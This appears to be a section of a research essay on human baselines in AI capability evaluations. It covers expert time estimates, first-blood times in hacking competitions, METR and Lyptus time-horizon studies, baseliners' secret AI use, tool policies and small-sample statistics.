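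Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, while none of them found more than 13 alone and the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. Most vulnerabilities appeared in only one or two people's reports, so a developer worried about organised criminals might prefer the group's total as its human baseline. But an attacker can also pool the results of many agent runs, and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. A fair comparison with ten people would therefore need at least ten runs.

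## Using expert estimates when nobody has been timed

Timing several experts on every task is expensive, and evaluators often have no human times for the hardest tasks. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues had human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. Most of METR's tasks of eight hours or more have only estimates. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) explains that a task has no measured time if nobody attempted it or if everyone who attempted it failed. The estimated tasks therefore probably include the ones that people find hardest.

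An estimate of expert time can change how capable a model looks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The best run by any of the seven models it compared completed 22 steps, which AISI estimates would take the expert about six hours. That is more than two thirds of the steps but less than half of the estimated time, because AISI puts the last ten steps at about eight hours. If an expert could do those ten in three hours, the same run would cover two thirds of the expert's time.

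### Ways of producing an estimate

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask one person. At METR, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert. Kwa and colleagues based their estimates partly on the times of similar tasks and partly on quality-assurance runs, in which someone checked that a task worked but didn't follow the rules for a timed baseline. Evaluators should record which source they used, because an estimate from an actual run is close to a measurement, while the accuracy of one from a similar task depends on how alike the tasks are.

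Asking several experts makes the result depend less on one person's blind spots. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many working days 13 high-impact historical cyberattacks would take a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers split the attacks into phases, and each expert took two attacks and gave a range for each phase. Experts who had the same attack then read each other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. About half of the attacks had only one estimate, on which a second expert gave anonymous feedback.

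Agreeing on whose time to estimate is probably the most useful part of this procedure. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same work, so two experts could give very different estimates and both be right if one imagined an insider and the other a newcomer.

A Delphi study is a more formal version, in which experts estimate separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used one for nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such panels are hard to scale, so the researchers also tried simulating experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated panels by checking whether their estimates respond sensibly to evidence, match quantities that researchers can verify, and agree with human experts. Both papers estimate risk, but the same checks would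 suit AI-drafted estimates of task times. Agreement with human experts is the weakest check, because a language model may have learned the experts' shared mistakes.

Competitions provide recorded times. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, rates a challenge by how long the median participant takes from opening its files to submitting the flag. Other evaluators use the first-blood time, which is how long the fastest team took.

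### How close estimates come to measured times

Some of METR's tasks have both successful timed attempts and an estimate made beforehand. METR found that about 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as judged by the timed attempts. A task estimated at two hours would therefore usually take between 30 minutes and eight hours. A single timed attempt is only a little more accurate, with 80% falling within about a factor of three. The errors of separate attempts partly cancel, so on METR's figures the geometric mean of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. Estimates may be less accurate overall, because METR could check only tasks that somebody had completed.

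Random errors in the ratings can bias METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. The tasks with the longest ratings tend to be ones that raters overestimated, so a strong model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR thinks this inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. It also thinks the errors lower 80% horizons, because a hard task with too short a rating makes a model that fails it look unreliable at easy work. METR's rough correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour and 16 minutes. METR is very unsure how much the 50% horizon should be reduced, and can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

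When a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous capability, overestimating the model's horizon is safer than underestimating it. But if the developer's threshold uses the 80% horizon, which AISI usually reports, noisy ratings probably make the model look weaker than it is.

Errors that vary with a task's length can also distort the trend. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues turned each of the annotators' four time ranges into a single rating by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. The table sets these ratings beside the contractors' times on six tasks:

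| Annotators' estimate | Rating | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min (two tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 480 min | – |

The contractors took more than eight times as long as estimated on the shortest tasks, but only 10% longer on the others. Part of the first gap comes from converting the rating "under 15 minutes" to 3.9 minutes, though the contractors' average was more than double even the 15-minute maximum. The annotators may have been right, since they were estimating for an engineer who already knew the code.

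Weak models mostly solve easy tasks, so low ratings on those tasks shorten their horizons far more than those of strong models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, about half the 143 days measured on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the low ratings may explain the difference. The tasks also differ, so the ratings may not be the only reason.

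The same thing could happen at the other end of METR's scale, where most ratings are now estimates. METR reports that Tom Cunningham, who works there, warned that a consistent error in rating long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Ratings from the fastest team

Sean Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to hacking. The best models he tested had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. He described the study as a rough research note that he did mainly to learn, and he explained how he got the human times.

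Only 40 of Peters's 552 tasks had times from a competition. These came from Cybench, a set of challenges from international competitions. Peters wrote another 200 very short command-line tasks, completed some by hand to see how long they took, and estimated the rest. For the remaining 312, he estimated a few himself, had Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and he relied more on the AI for the longer and more complex tasks, where he would have been least able to spot its mistakes.

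Peters used the Cybench times, which were first-blood times, as reference points for rating the other capture-the-flag tasks. Every task longer than ten minutes therefore had either a first-blood time or an estimate anchored to first-blood times.

A first-blood time is usually much shorter than a typical expert's time, and the gap grows with the number of teams. Suppose a typical team needs an hour for a challenge and teams' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners. The fastest of 10 teams would then take about 18 minutes, the fastest of 100 would take 8 or 9 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 would take about 5. The challenge is equally hard in each case, but its rating drops because more teams entered. Teams can also split a challenge among several members, so the elapsed time may be less than the total time they spent working.

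First-blood times can also be too long, because a team may sleep or work on other challenges first. The longest time in Cybench is 25 hours, and it's unlikely that anyone worked that long without a break. Hack The Box partly avoids this problem by starting the clock when a participant opens the challenge.

On balance, first-blood times probably underestimate how long tasks take a typical professional, and so underestimate the model's horizon. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once its model can do hacking tasks that take a professional an hour. A model with a six-minute horizon based on first-blood times seems far from that limit. But if professionals take seven to ten times as long as the fastest team, the model's horizon is 42 to 60 minutes, which is near or at the limit. Comparing the six-minute figure with the limit would be fair only if the developer had also set the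 limit in the fastest team's time.

When a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, pointed out that first-blood times record the fastest of a group, Peters agreed. He thought this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's horizons for software work.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) adopted Hack The Box's way of measuring time and recalculated the horizon, counting different shares of the top human teams as experts. The results stayed within a similar order of magnitude. That is reassuring for a trend that spans years, but it leaves room for a tenfold difference, such as six minutes versus an hour.

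### From six minutes to three hours

Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, set out to fix these weaknesses. Peters planned to pay a security expert for time estimates, check the estimates against first-blood times where these existed, run each model several times, and add tasks based on real software flaws. The work grew into Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. It sought to collect real times through a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, which offered security professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills.

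Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, summarises the resulting study, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for a new dataset of 291 tasks, though many of the human times are still estimates rather than measured times. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

The headline time horizon for hacking in Lyptus's study is more than 30 times the one in Peters's, but better models explain only part of the difference. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in Peters's study, came out about ten months before the newest models in Lyptus's. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus found for recent models, horizons would grow a little more than threefold in that time. On its own software tasks, METR estimated o3's horizon at 121 minutes and later estimated Opus 4.6's at about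 12 hours, a sixfold gain. Dividing the thirtyfold increase by these two growth figures leaves a factor of roughly five to ten that comes from differences in how the studies measured horizons.

Better ratings could account for all of that factor. In the example with 100 teams, first-blood times were too short by a factor of about seven. But Lyptus also changed the budget and the tasks. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and stopped it after 15 or 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command). Lyptus allowed two million tokens, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a larger budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. The new tasks may also suit models better or worse than the old ones.

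Both studies tested o3, so comparing its two horizons would remove the effect of better models, but any difference could still come from the new ratings, the larger budgets or the new tasks. To isolate the effect of the ratings, a researcher would keep Peters's record of which tasks each model solved, replace his times with the professionals' times for the same tasks, and fit the curves again.

The estimated rate of progress also changed. Peters's trend, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of five months. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the same period, about half as fast. Lyptus's other figure, 5.7 months, is closer to Peters's but covers only models released since 2024. As with SWE-bench Verified, new ratings may have changed the estimates for weak and strong models by different factors.

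### Checking a set of estimates

An evaluator can check estimates by timing people on a random subset of the tasks, ideally drawn separately from each range of estimated lengths. If evaluators or baseliners choose the tasks instead, they will tend to pick ones that people can finish, and the estimates for the hardest tasks will go unchecked. The evaluator should record the estimates, and a description of the person they refer to, before timing anyone, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the measured times. If a baseliner fails a task, the time they spent still counts as a minimum for how long the task would take them.

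The evaluator then compares the measured time with the estimate for each timed task. If the ratio is about the same at every length, one correction factor is enough. If it isn't, a simple option is to fit a line to the logarithms:

log(measured time) = a + b × log(estimated time)

The ratio is constant when b is 1, and when b is below 1 the estimates are too low for short tasks relative to long ones. The two averages from SWE-bench Verified give a b of about 0.4. On the line through them, a task rated at 30 minutes would take contractors about 75 minutes.

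The same line predicts that a task rated at eight hours would take less than four, which is shorter than the annotators' minimum for that range. The line fails there because the contractors attempted no tasks that long. The six tasks also fit a constant delay of 10 to 30 minutes for learning the code, which would make a task rated at 30 minutes take 40 to 60. Six tasks are too few to show which correction is right, and neither is safe to apply to tasks much longer than the ones people attempted.

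The subset therefore has to include some of the longest tasks, which cost the most to time. If that is impossible, an evaluator could time experts on separate phases of a long attack. This would catch large errors in the estimates for each phase but would not measure the time an attacker spends working out what to do next.

The corrected times are still uncertain, and the evaluator has to account for that uncertainty when estimating the model's horizon. One way is to draw a plausible time for every untimed task from the spread around the fitted line, calculate the horizon, and repeat this a thousand times. The evaluator should also vary the fitted line in each round. Otherwise the range of horizons will be too narrow, because it will leave out the uncertainty in the correction.

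Adding random noise to the uncorrected estimates instead would be a mistake, because it would add to the errors they already contain. METR used this effect to correct the time horizon for Opus 4.6, with a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added increasing amounts of noise to the task times, recalculated the horizon on 200 altered datasets at each level, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. When METR added about as much noise as the times already seemed to contain, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the corrected horizon is very rough.

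If the errors in expert estimates are as large as those in METR's, timing ten tasks would establish the average bias only to within about a factor of two, and timing forty would narrow that to about a factor of one and a half. A developer arguing that its model is below a limit should therefore compare the limit with the upper end of the range of horizons.

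## Keeping AI assistance out of the baseline

Evaluators can only check estimates against measured times if they know how people did the work, and it has become hard to be sure that people worked without AI. Some baseliners use AI secretly, and other people refuse to join a study that forbids it. Monitoring can reduce secret use, and higher pay may reduce refusals. AI is also a normal part of work in many professions, so whether evaluators should forbid it depends on what the baseline is for.

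### Baseliners who secretly use AI

Secret AI use by participants usually makes a model look safer than it is. It raises people's success rates, so the model looks weaker by comparison. In an uplift trial, it gives the control group some of the benefit the trial is meant to measure. In a timed baseline, it usually makes tasks look shorter, which shortens the model's measured time horizon. But AI can also slow people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer when they could use it.

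A few baseliners who secretly use AI can distort a task's rating, because METR's method counts only successful attempts and people with AI may succeed more often. Suppose a task takes 8 hours unaided and 2 hours with AI, and that 40% of people succeed without AI and 90% with it. If 13% of baseliners secretly use AI, they make up a quarter of the successes, and the geometric mean of the successful times falls from 8 hours to about 5.6.

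*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) estimated the 13% rate used in this example for the control group of an online experiment in Argentina. Participants answered a work email from a fictional boss and could earn up to about $18, depending on how well they did. The researchers told them not to seek outside help, warned anyone who left the page, and saved a copy of each answer every minute. Even so, 31% of the control group left the page during the task. Saved answers from 6% of the group contained direct signs of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, and answers from another 7% suddenly grew much longer. This method would miss someone who retyped an AI's answer by hand, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted the email in another program.

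Access to AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations. If AI helped the control participants who secretly used it as much as it helped everyone else, the effect would have been about 1.44 without them, so their AI use lowered the measured effect by roughly a seventh.

Rates of secret AI use vary widely with where researchers recruit. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms for online workers (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). On Prolific, which is popular with academic researchers, 8% of participants admitted using AI or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it, compared with 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

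Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with much lower figures. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, compared with 16% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and hasn't let outside researchers test the detection tool. The study was also meant to detect automated respondents, so its low figures are weak evidence of how many people ask a chatbot for help.

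Programming is closer to the work in most baselines. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran several pilots of a coding experiment that paid a flat $150. In the first, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. After the researchers made the warnings stricter, about 25% still did. With only 39 and 107 participants in these pilots, the drop could be due to chance. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could record screens, and found no AI use in the control group. Because they changed the platform and the monitoring at once, the recordings may have deterred people or the new participants may have been more honest.

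Technical barriers can create new problems without eliminating AI use. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In a baseline, those answers would count as failures and make the task look harder than it is.

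Researchers who look for secret AI use afterwards often rely on weak clues. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, nearly two thirds mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else. Although that difference wasn't statistically significant, it doesn't support the idea that secret users finish early.

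Active Site had much more control over its trial of novices because the participants worked in its laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave them laptops and phones that kept the control arm from reaching AI tools, and also blocked those tools on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. They blocked email and messaging, let people read forums but not post on them, and kept the two arms in separate spaces. They also told participants not to study the tasks at home, but this was much harder to enforce over eight weeks.

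In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since people don't always admit to using AI. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it, although the researchers had flagged five of them for AI use.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial of written and coding tasks. They had the control group search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and they logged every request to the models on the study's own platform. The logs wouldn't capture use of a different chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out. They argue that people had little reason to cheat, because most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for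 good answers.

The control group scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 28% for the group with AI, which is some evidence that the control group mostly followed the rule against using AI. If members who secretly used AI also scored 28%, they could have produced at most about 18% of the control group's answers, even if everyone else in the group scored zero.

Hourly pay probably reduces the temptation to use AI. A flat fee, like the one in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, lets people earn the same money for less effort if they use AI. METR's bonuses for success and speed give its baseliners an even stronger motive. But nobody seems to have measured how much the form of payment matters. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial of this question, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which is due to end this month.

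Screen recordings provide the most direct evidence of whether participants used AI. Becker and colleagues reviewed 54 recordings of tasks on which AI was forbidden and found that developers had used it in three. At least one case seems to have been an accident, which is plausible because code editors have AI built in. Some developers switched to a different editor for these tasks to avoid using AI by accident. An evaluator who finds such a case can discard the attempt, so for timed tasks recordings are more useful than warnings or questions afterwards.

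### People who won't work without AI

Monitoring doesn't help when people refuse to take part. METR (2026) reported in February that people had refused to join the follow-up to Becker and colleagues' study. The 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

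An increasing share of the developers METR approached didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. Its interviews and surveys suggest that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. In the first study, one developer earning $150 an hour had already said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work.

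The missing people and tasks make the results hard to interpret. Developers who had also taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) attempts to correct for the missing people and tasks, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, and gives an estimate of about 20%. Any such correction depends on a guess about how much AI would have helped the developers who stayed away.

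METR was measuring the effect of AI, but refusals to work without AI can also bias a baseline that only measures how hard tasks are. The evaluator chooses the tasks, but baseliners can turn them down or give up. They will probably be least willing to work without AI on tasks it does well.

Suppose a test includes 20 tasks that each take about 20 hours unaided, and a model can do eight of them. Baseliners know that AI is good at those eight and refuse to do six of them by hand. If the evaluator drops the tasks that nobody completed, 14 remain and the model can do only two. Its success rate falls from 40% to 14%, although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator could keep the six tasks and estimate their times, but most of the tasks the model can do would then have only estimated times.

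It is harder to predict how losing people who refuse to work without AI would affect completion times. Those still willing to work unaided may be more practised at it than their colleagues, which would make tasks look too short and the model too weak. But if the most skilled people are also the heaviest users of AI, the remaining baseliners will be slower than the profession as a whole, making tasks look too long and the model too strong. Evaluators can look for this by asking baseliners how much they normally use AI and checking whether the heavy users take longer without it. It also helps to report how many people refused, and which tasks.

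METR is considering shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay. It may also return to assigning fixed tasks, so that people can't choose only the tasks they don't mind doing without AI. It could also have each person work either always with AI or never with it, but it expects more people would refuse to take part. An AI-free baseline has the same problem, because it asks everyone to do every task without AI.

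### Deciding which tools to allow

An evaluator has to decide which tools baseliners may use. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same external tools as the AI system. This rule makes sense for web browsers and debuggers, but it doesn't settle whether people may consult an AI. An evaluator can use an AI-free baseline, a fixed-date baseline that allows the AI tools available on a stated date, or a current-tool baseline that allows whatever tools people use at the time of the test.

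If a task takes a person 8 hours unaided and 2 hours with this year's AI tools, a model that succeeds half the time on such tasks has a horizon of 8 hours on the AI-free baseline but 2 hours on the current-tool baseline. If a developer has promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 4 hours, the model has passed that limit on the AI-free baseline but not on the current-tool one.

Now suppose that next year's model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 32 hours unaided. People need 8 hours for these tasks with this year's tools and 2 hours with next year's.

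| Baseline | Horizon of this year's model | Horizon of next year's model |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Tools fixed at this year's | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Current tools | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The current-tool baseline shows no progress and never triggers the safeguards, although next year's model can do work that would take an unaided person four times as long as the work this year's model can do. A moving baseline can hide a large increase in what AI can do for an attacker, because people's tools improve along with the models. The fixed-date baseline shows the fourfold increase and puts this year's model below the limit and next year's above it. A limit in hours therefore means little unless the developer also says which tools the people had.

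The best argument for allowing AI in the baseline is that attackers have it too, as in the case of the unskilled hacker whose agents breached 14 companies. If criminals can do a job in two hours with existing tools, releasing another model that can do it adds less danger than an AI-free baseline would suggest. Allowing current tools also reflects the way many professionals now work, and people are more willing to take part.

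*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build and improve AI agents. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The AI agent, which also ran on Opus 4.8, scored below the better of the two people on most tasks. Since people could use the same model as the agent, this comparison mainly shows what a person can add to Opus 4.8. An inability argument requires a measure of how hard the tasks are for someone working alone, which this baseline doesn't provide.

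Times are also harder to measure when people use agents. METR found that developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and had trouble reporting how long each task had taken. A task that takes two hours from start to finish might need only 20 minutes of a person's attention, and an evaluator has to decide which to count.

Comparing each new model only with the tools people already have can also make a series of small increases look harmless. Suppose 1% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and each new model raises the number who can by 30%. After eight releases, about 8% of novices can do it, but each comparison would show only the latest 30% increase. An AI-free baseline would show the whole increase.

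As a compromise, an evaluator could limit the baseline to tools available by a fixed date. If that date is just before a model's release, the comparison measures what the model adds, and keeping the same date for later models measures the total added since then. The tools have to remain available, which is easier with a model that anyone can download than with one a company may withdraw. The choice of date affects the result, because a later date makes the same model look weaker.

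The AI-free baseline is the easiest to compare across years, but it may shift too if people lose skills they no longer practise. In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, developers who had used AI while learning a new programming library scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, taken without AI, than those who had learned without it. Cruces and colleagues found no such loss when they took AI away from their participants. Both experiments were short, so neither shows what years of relying on AI would do. If unaided skills do decline, future baseliners will take longer, and models will look more capable by comparison. Evaluators can keep their existing unaided times for old tasks, but they will need new baseliners for the harder tasks needed to test newer models.

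An argument that a model can't do harmful work should rest on an AI-free baseline, because it concerns what the model can do, regardless of what other tools people have. A developer who argues instead that releasing a model would add little to existing risks also needs a fixed-date baseline. To convert between the two baselines, an evaluator can give some of the test's tasks to two similar groups of people, one with the permitted tools and one without. The tools may speed up some tasks much more than others, so a single conversion factor for the whole test could be misleading.

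METR's original time-horizon study put HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on one scale, although the RE-Bench baseliners were allowed to use AI and the HCAST baseliners weren't. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the RE-Bench scores. METR used the average RE-Bench baseline score as the target for models and rated these tasks at eight hours. If AI raised that average, an unaided person would need more than eight hours to reach it, so the ratings would be too short for an otherwise AI-free scale. RE-Bench supplied half of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, so any error would matter most for the models with the longest horizons.

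## How much a small sample of people can show

Stopping participants from using AI doesn't improve a baseline much if only a few people took part. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn set a minimum of two for TasteVal. With groups this small, luck has a large effect on the result.

If three apprentices attempt a hacking task and all fail, it is tempting to conclude that apprentices can't do it. But suppose a share p of all apprentices could. Each randomly chosen apprentice then fails with probability 1 − p, and n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator can rule out any p so high that n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the one for which

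(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three apprentices all fail a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of apprentices who could solve it is 63% (1 minus the cube root of 0.05). Even if 60% could solve it, three in a row would fail about 6% of the time. The limit falls to 26% if ten apprentices all fail, and to about 10% if thirty do. Getting it below 1% would take 299 failures without a success.

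*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 61% of attempts at METR's HCAST tasks succeeded, but that only 110 of the 189 tasks had any successes. If four people attempt one of the other 79 tasks and all fail, 53% of similar people could still be able to solve it.

An inability argument needs tasks that practitioners can do, so it depends more on the opposite result. If all three apprentices succeed, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/3), so the true success rate could be as low as 37%. If ten out of ten succeed, the lower limit rises to 74%.

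Even large trials leave a wide range of possible success rates. Five of the 76 people in Active Site's control arm completed the core workflow, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 15%. RAND's hacking trial had 157 participants in two arms (Aguirre and colleagues). If nobody in an arm of 78 had solved a challenge, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 4%.

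Having each person attempt many tasks helps less than it seems to. In an earlier example, five apprentices attempted 20 tasks each and solved 6, 8, 9, 11 and 17, an average of 10.2. Treating these as 100 independent attempts gives a 95% range of about 8 to 12 for the average apprentice. But someone who is good at one task tends to be good at the others, so the sample is effectively five people. The range calculated from their five scores is 5 to 15. A model that solved 14 would look clearly better than the average apprentice only by the first calculation.

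### How far a measured time can be off

To work out how much people's times vary, METR used the tasks that several baseliners had completed. The logarithms of their times had a standard deviation of 0.78 around the task's typical value. Averaging n people divides this by √n, so 95% of the time, their geometric mean should be within a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.78/√n) of the whole group's. The table sets this beside the limit for failures:

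| Number of people | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Likely error in the typical time if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Up to a factor of 4.6 |
| 2 | 78% | Up to a factor of 2.9 |
| 3 | 63% | Up to a factor of 2.4 |
| 4 | 53% | Up to a factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 26% | Up to a factor of 1.6 |
| 30 | 10% | Up to a factor of 1.3 |

If a task typically takes this group two hours, a rating based on two people could easily be anywhere from 41 minutes to almost six hours. With three people, it could be anywhere from 50 minutes to 4.8 hours.

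These figures depend on already knowing how much people's times vary, which METR could estimate only by combining many tasks. If three people take 40, 90 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 86.5 minutes. With METR's figure for the spread, the typical time is probably between 36 minutes and 3.5 hours. An evaluator who had to estimate the spread from those three times alone would get a range of 13 minutes to more than nine hours.

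Errors in individual task times partly cancel across a large suite. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying each task's time by a random factor, based on how much real baselines vary, and repeating the analysis 10,000 times. This had little effect on the trend, partly because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest (METR).

But the errors cancel only if they are independent. In the Lyptus study of hacking, ten professionals calibrated the times for 291 tasks (The Decoder). Suppose some security professionals are consistently faster than others, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of their times. Even if all ten contributed equally, the group could be too fast or too slow by a factor of about 1.4. That error would affect every task, so adding more tasks wouldn't reduce it.

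### What the published error bars leave out

METR calculates the uncertainty in a model's time horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the result might change with a different selection of tasks. It works like this:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite until there are as many as before. A family can come up more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
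2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the success curve to this new dataset and record the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

Drawing task families and tasks before attempts keeps near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence. Repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way, so eight attempts at one task are much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

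The intervals for the best models are already wide, but they leave out the uncertainty in the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR fixed the task times before calculating its intervals, so a task rated at two hours stays at two hours in every resample, even if the rating comes from one person. METR acknowledges that its model doesn't include this uncertainty. AISI also resamples only tasks and runs for its cyber horizons.

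One fix is to add a fourth level that resamples the baseliners, but this works badly when a task has only one successful baseliner, because every resample contains the same time. For such tasks, an evaluator can instead draw plausible times, as with expert estimates.

Witkin argues that no one can calculate proper confidence intervals for METR's baselines, because the same people did several tasks and the sample is biased. According to Witkin, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each. An evaluator can handle the first problem by resampling people rather than individual attempts, so that all of a fast person's times enter or leave the dataset together.

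The second problem is more serious, and resampling can't fix it. If everyone METR recruited works twice as fast as the profession, so does everyone in every resample. Suppose the reported horizon is one hour, with an interval from 30 minutes to two hours. Measured against the whole profession, it should be two hours, with an interval from one to four. No one could detect the mistake from the baseliners' results alone.

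### Recruiting the wrong people

A larger sample can make the error from recruiting unrepresentative people more misleading. If a task typically takes apprentices 120 minutes, but the ones an evaluator can recruit typically take 90, a sample of three gives an uncertainty range wide enough to include 120. A sample of a hundred narrows the range to between 77 and 105 minutes, so the evaluator would confidently reject the true figure.

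Romero and colleagues observe that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that small convenience samples and missing uncertainty figures are widespread problems. Such a sample can make a model look too weak or too strong, depending on how its members differ from the group the safety claim is about.

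A baseline drawn from graduates of leading universities usually makes a model look weaker than it should. METR requires its HCAST baseliners to pass a test task in their field and to have either a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience. These people probably solve more tasks than the average professional and finish them sooner. But METR thinks that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. If the same baseline were used to represent those engineers, it would make the model look too strong.

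People who volunteer for difficult technical puzzles are likely to enjoy them and to have had more practice than most, which makes the model look weaker by comparison. The effect grows if volunteers can choose their tasks, since they will tend to pick ones they expect to solve. Other differences between volunteers and their peers are harder to interpret. Lyptus advertised for security professionals on a jobs board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good (Lyptus Research). The board's readers may be unusually worried about AI, but that doesn't show whether they are unusually good at hacking.

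*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that poorly motivated or poorly equipped participants can set the baseline too low and so make a model look more dangerous than it is.

People the evaluator knows may be familiar with this style of test or as capable as the evaluator's own staff, and either would make the model look weaker. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its own employees set the times for the questions that take seconds. Witkin nevertheless thinks METR's times are too long, which would make models look too strong. Two of his reasons are that baseliners often worked outside their speciality and that METR paid them by the hour.

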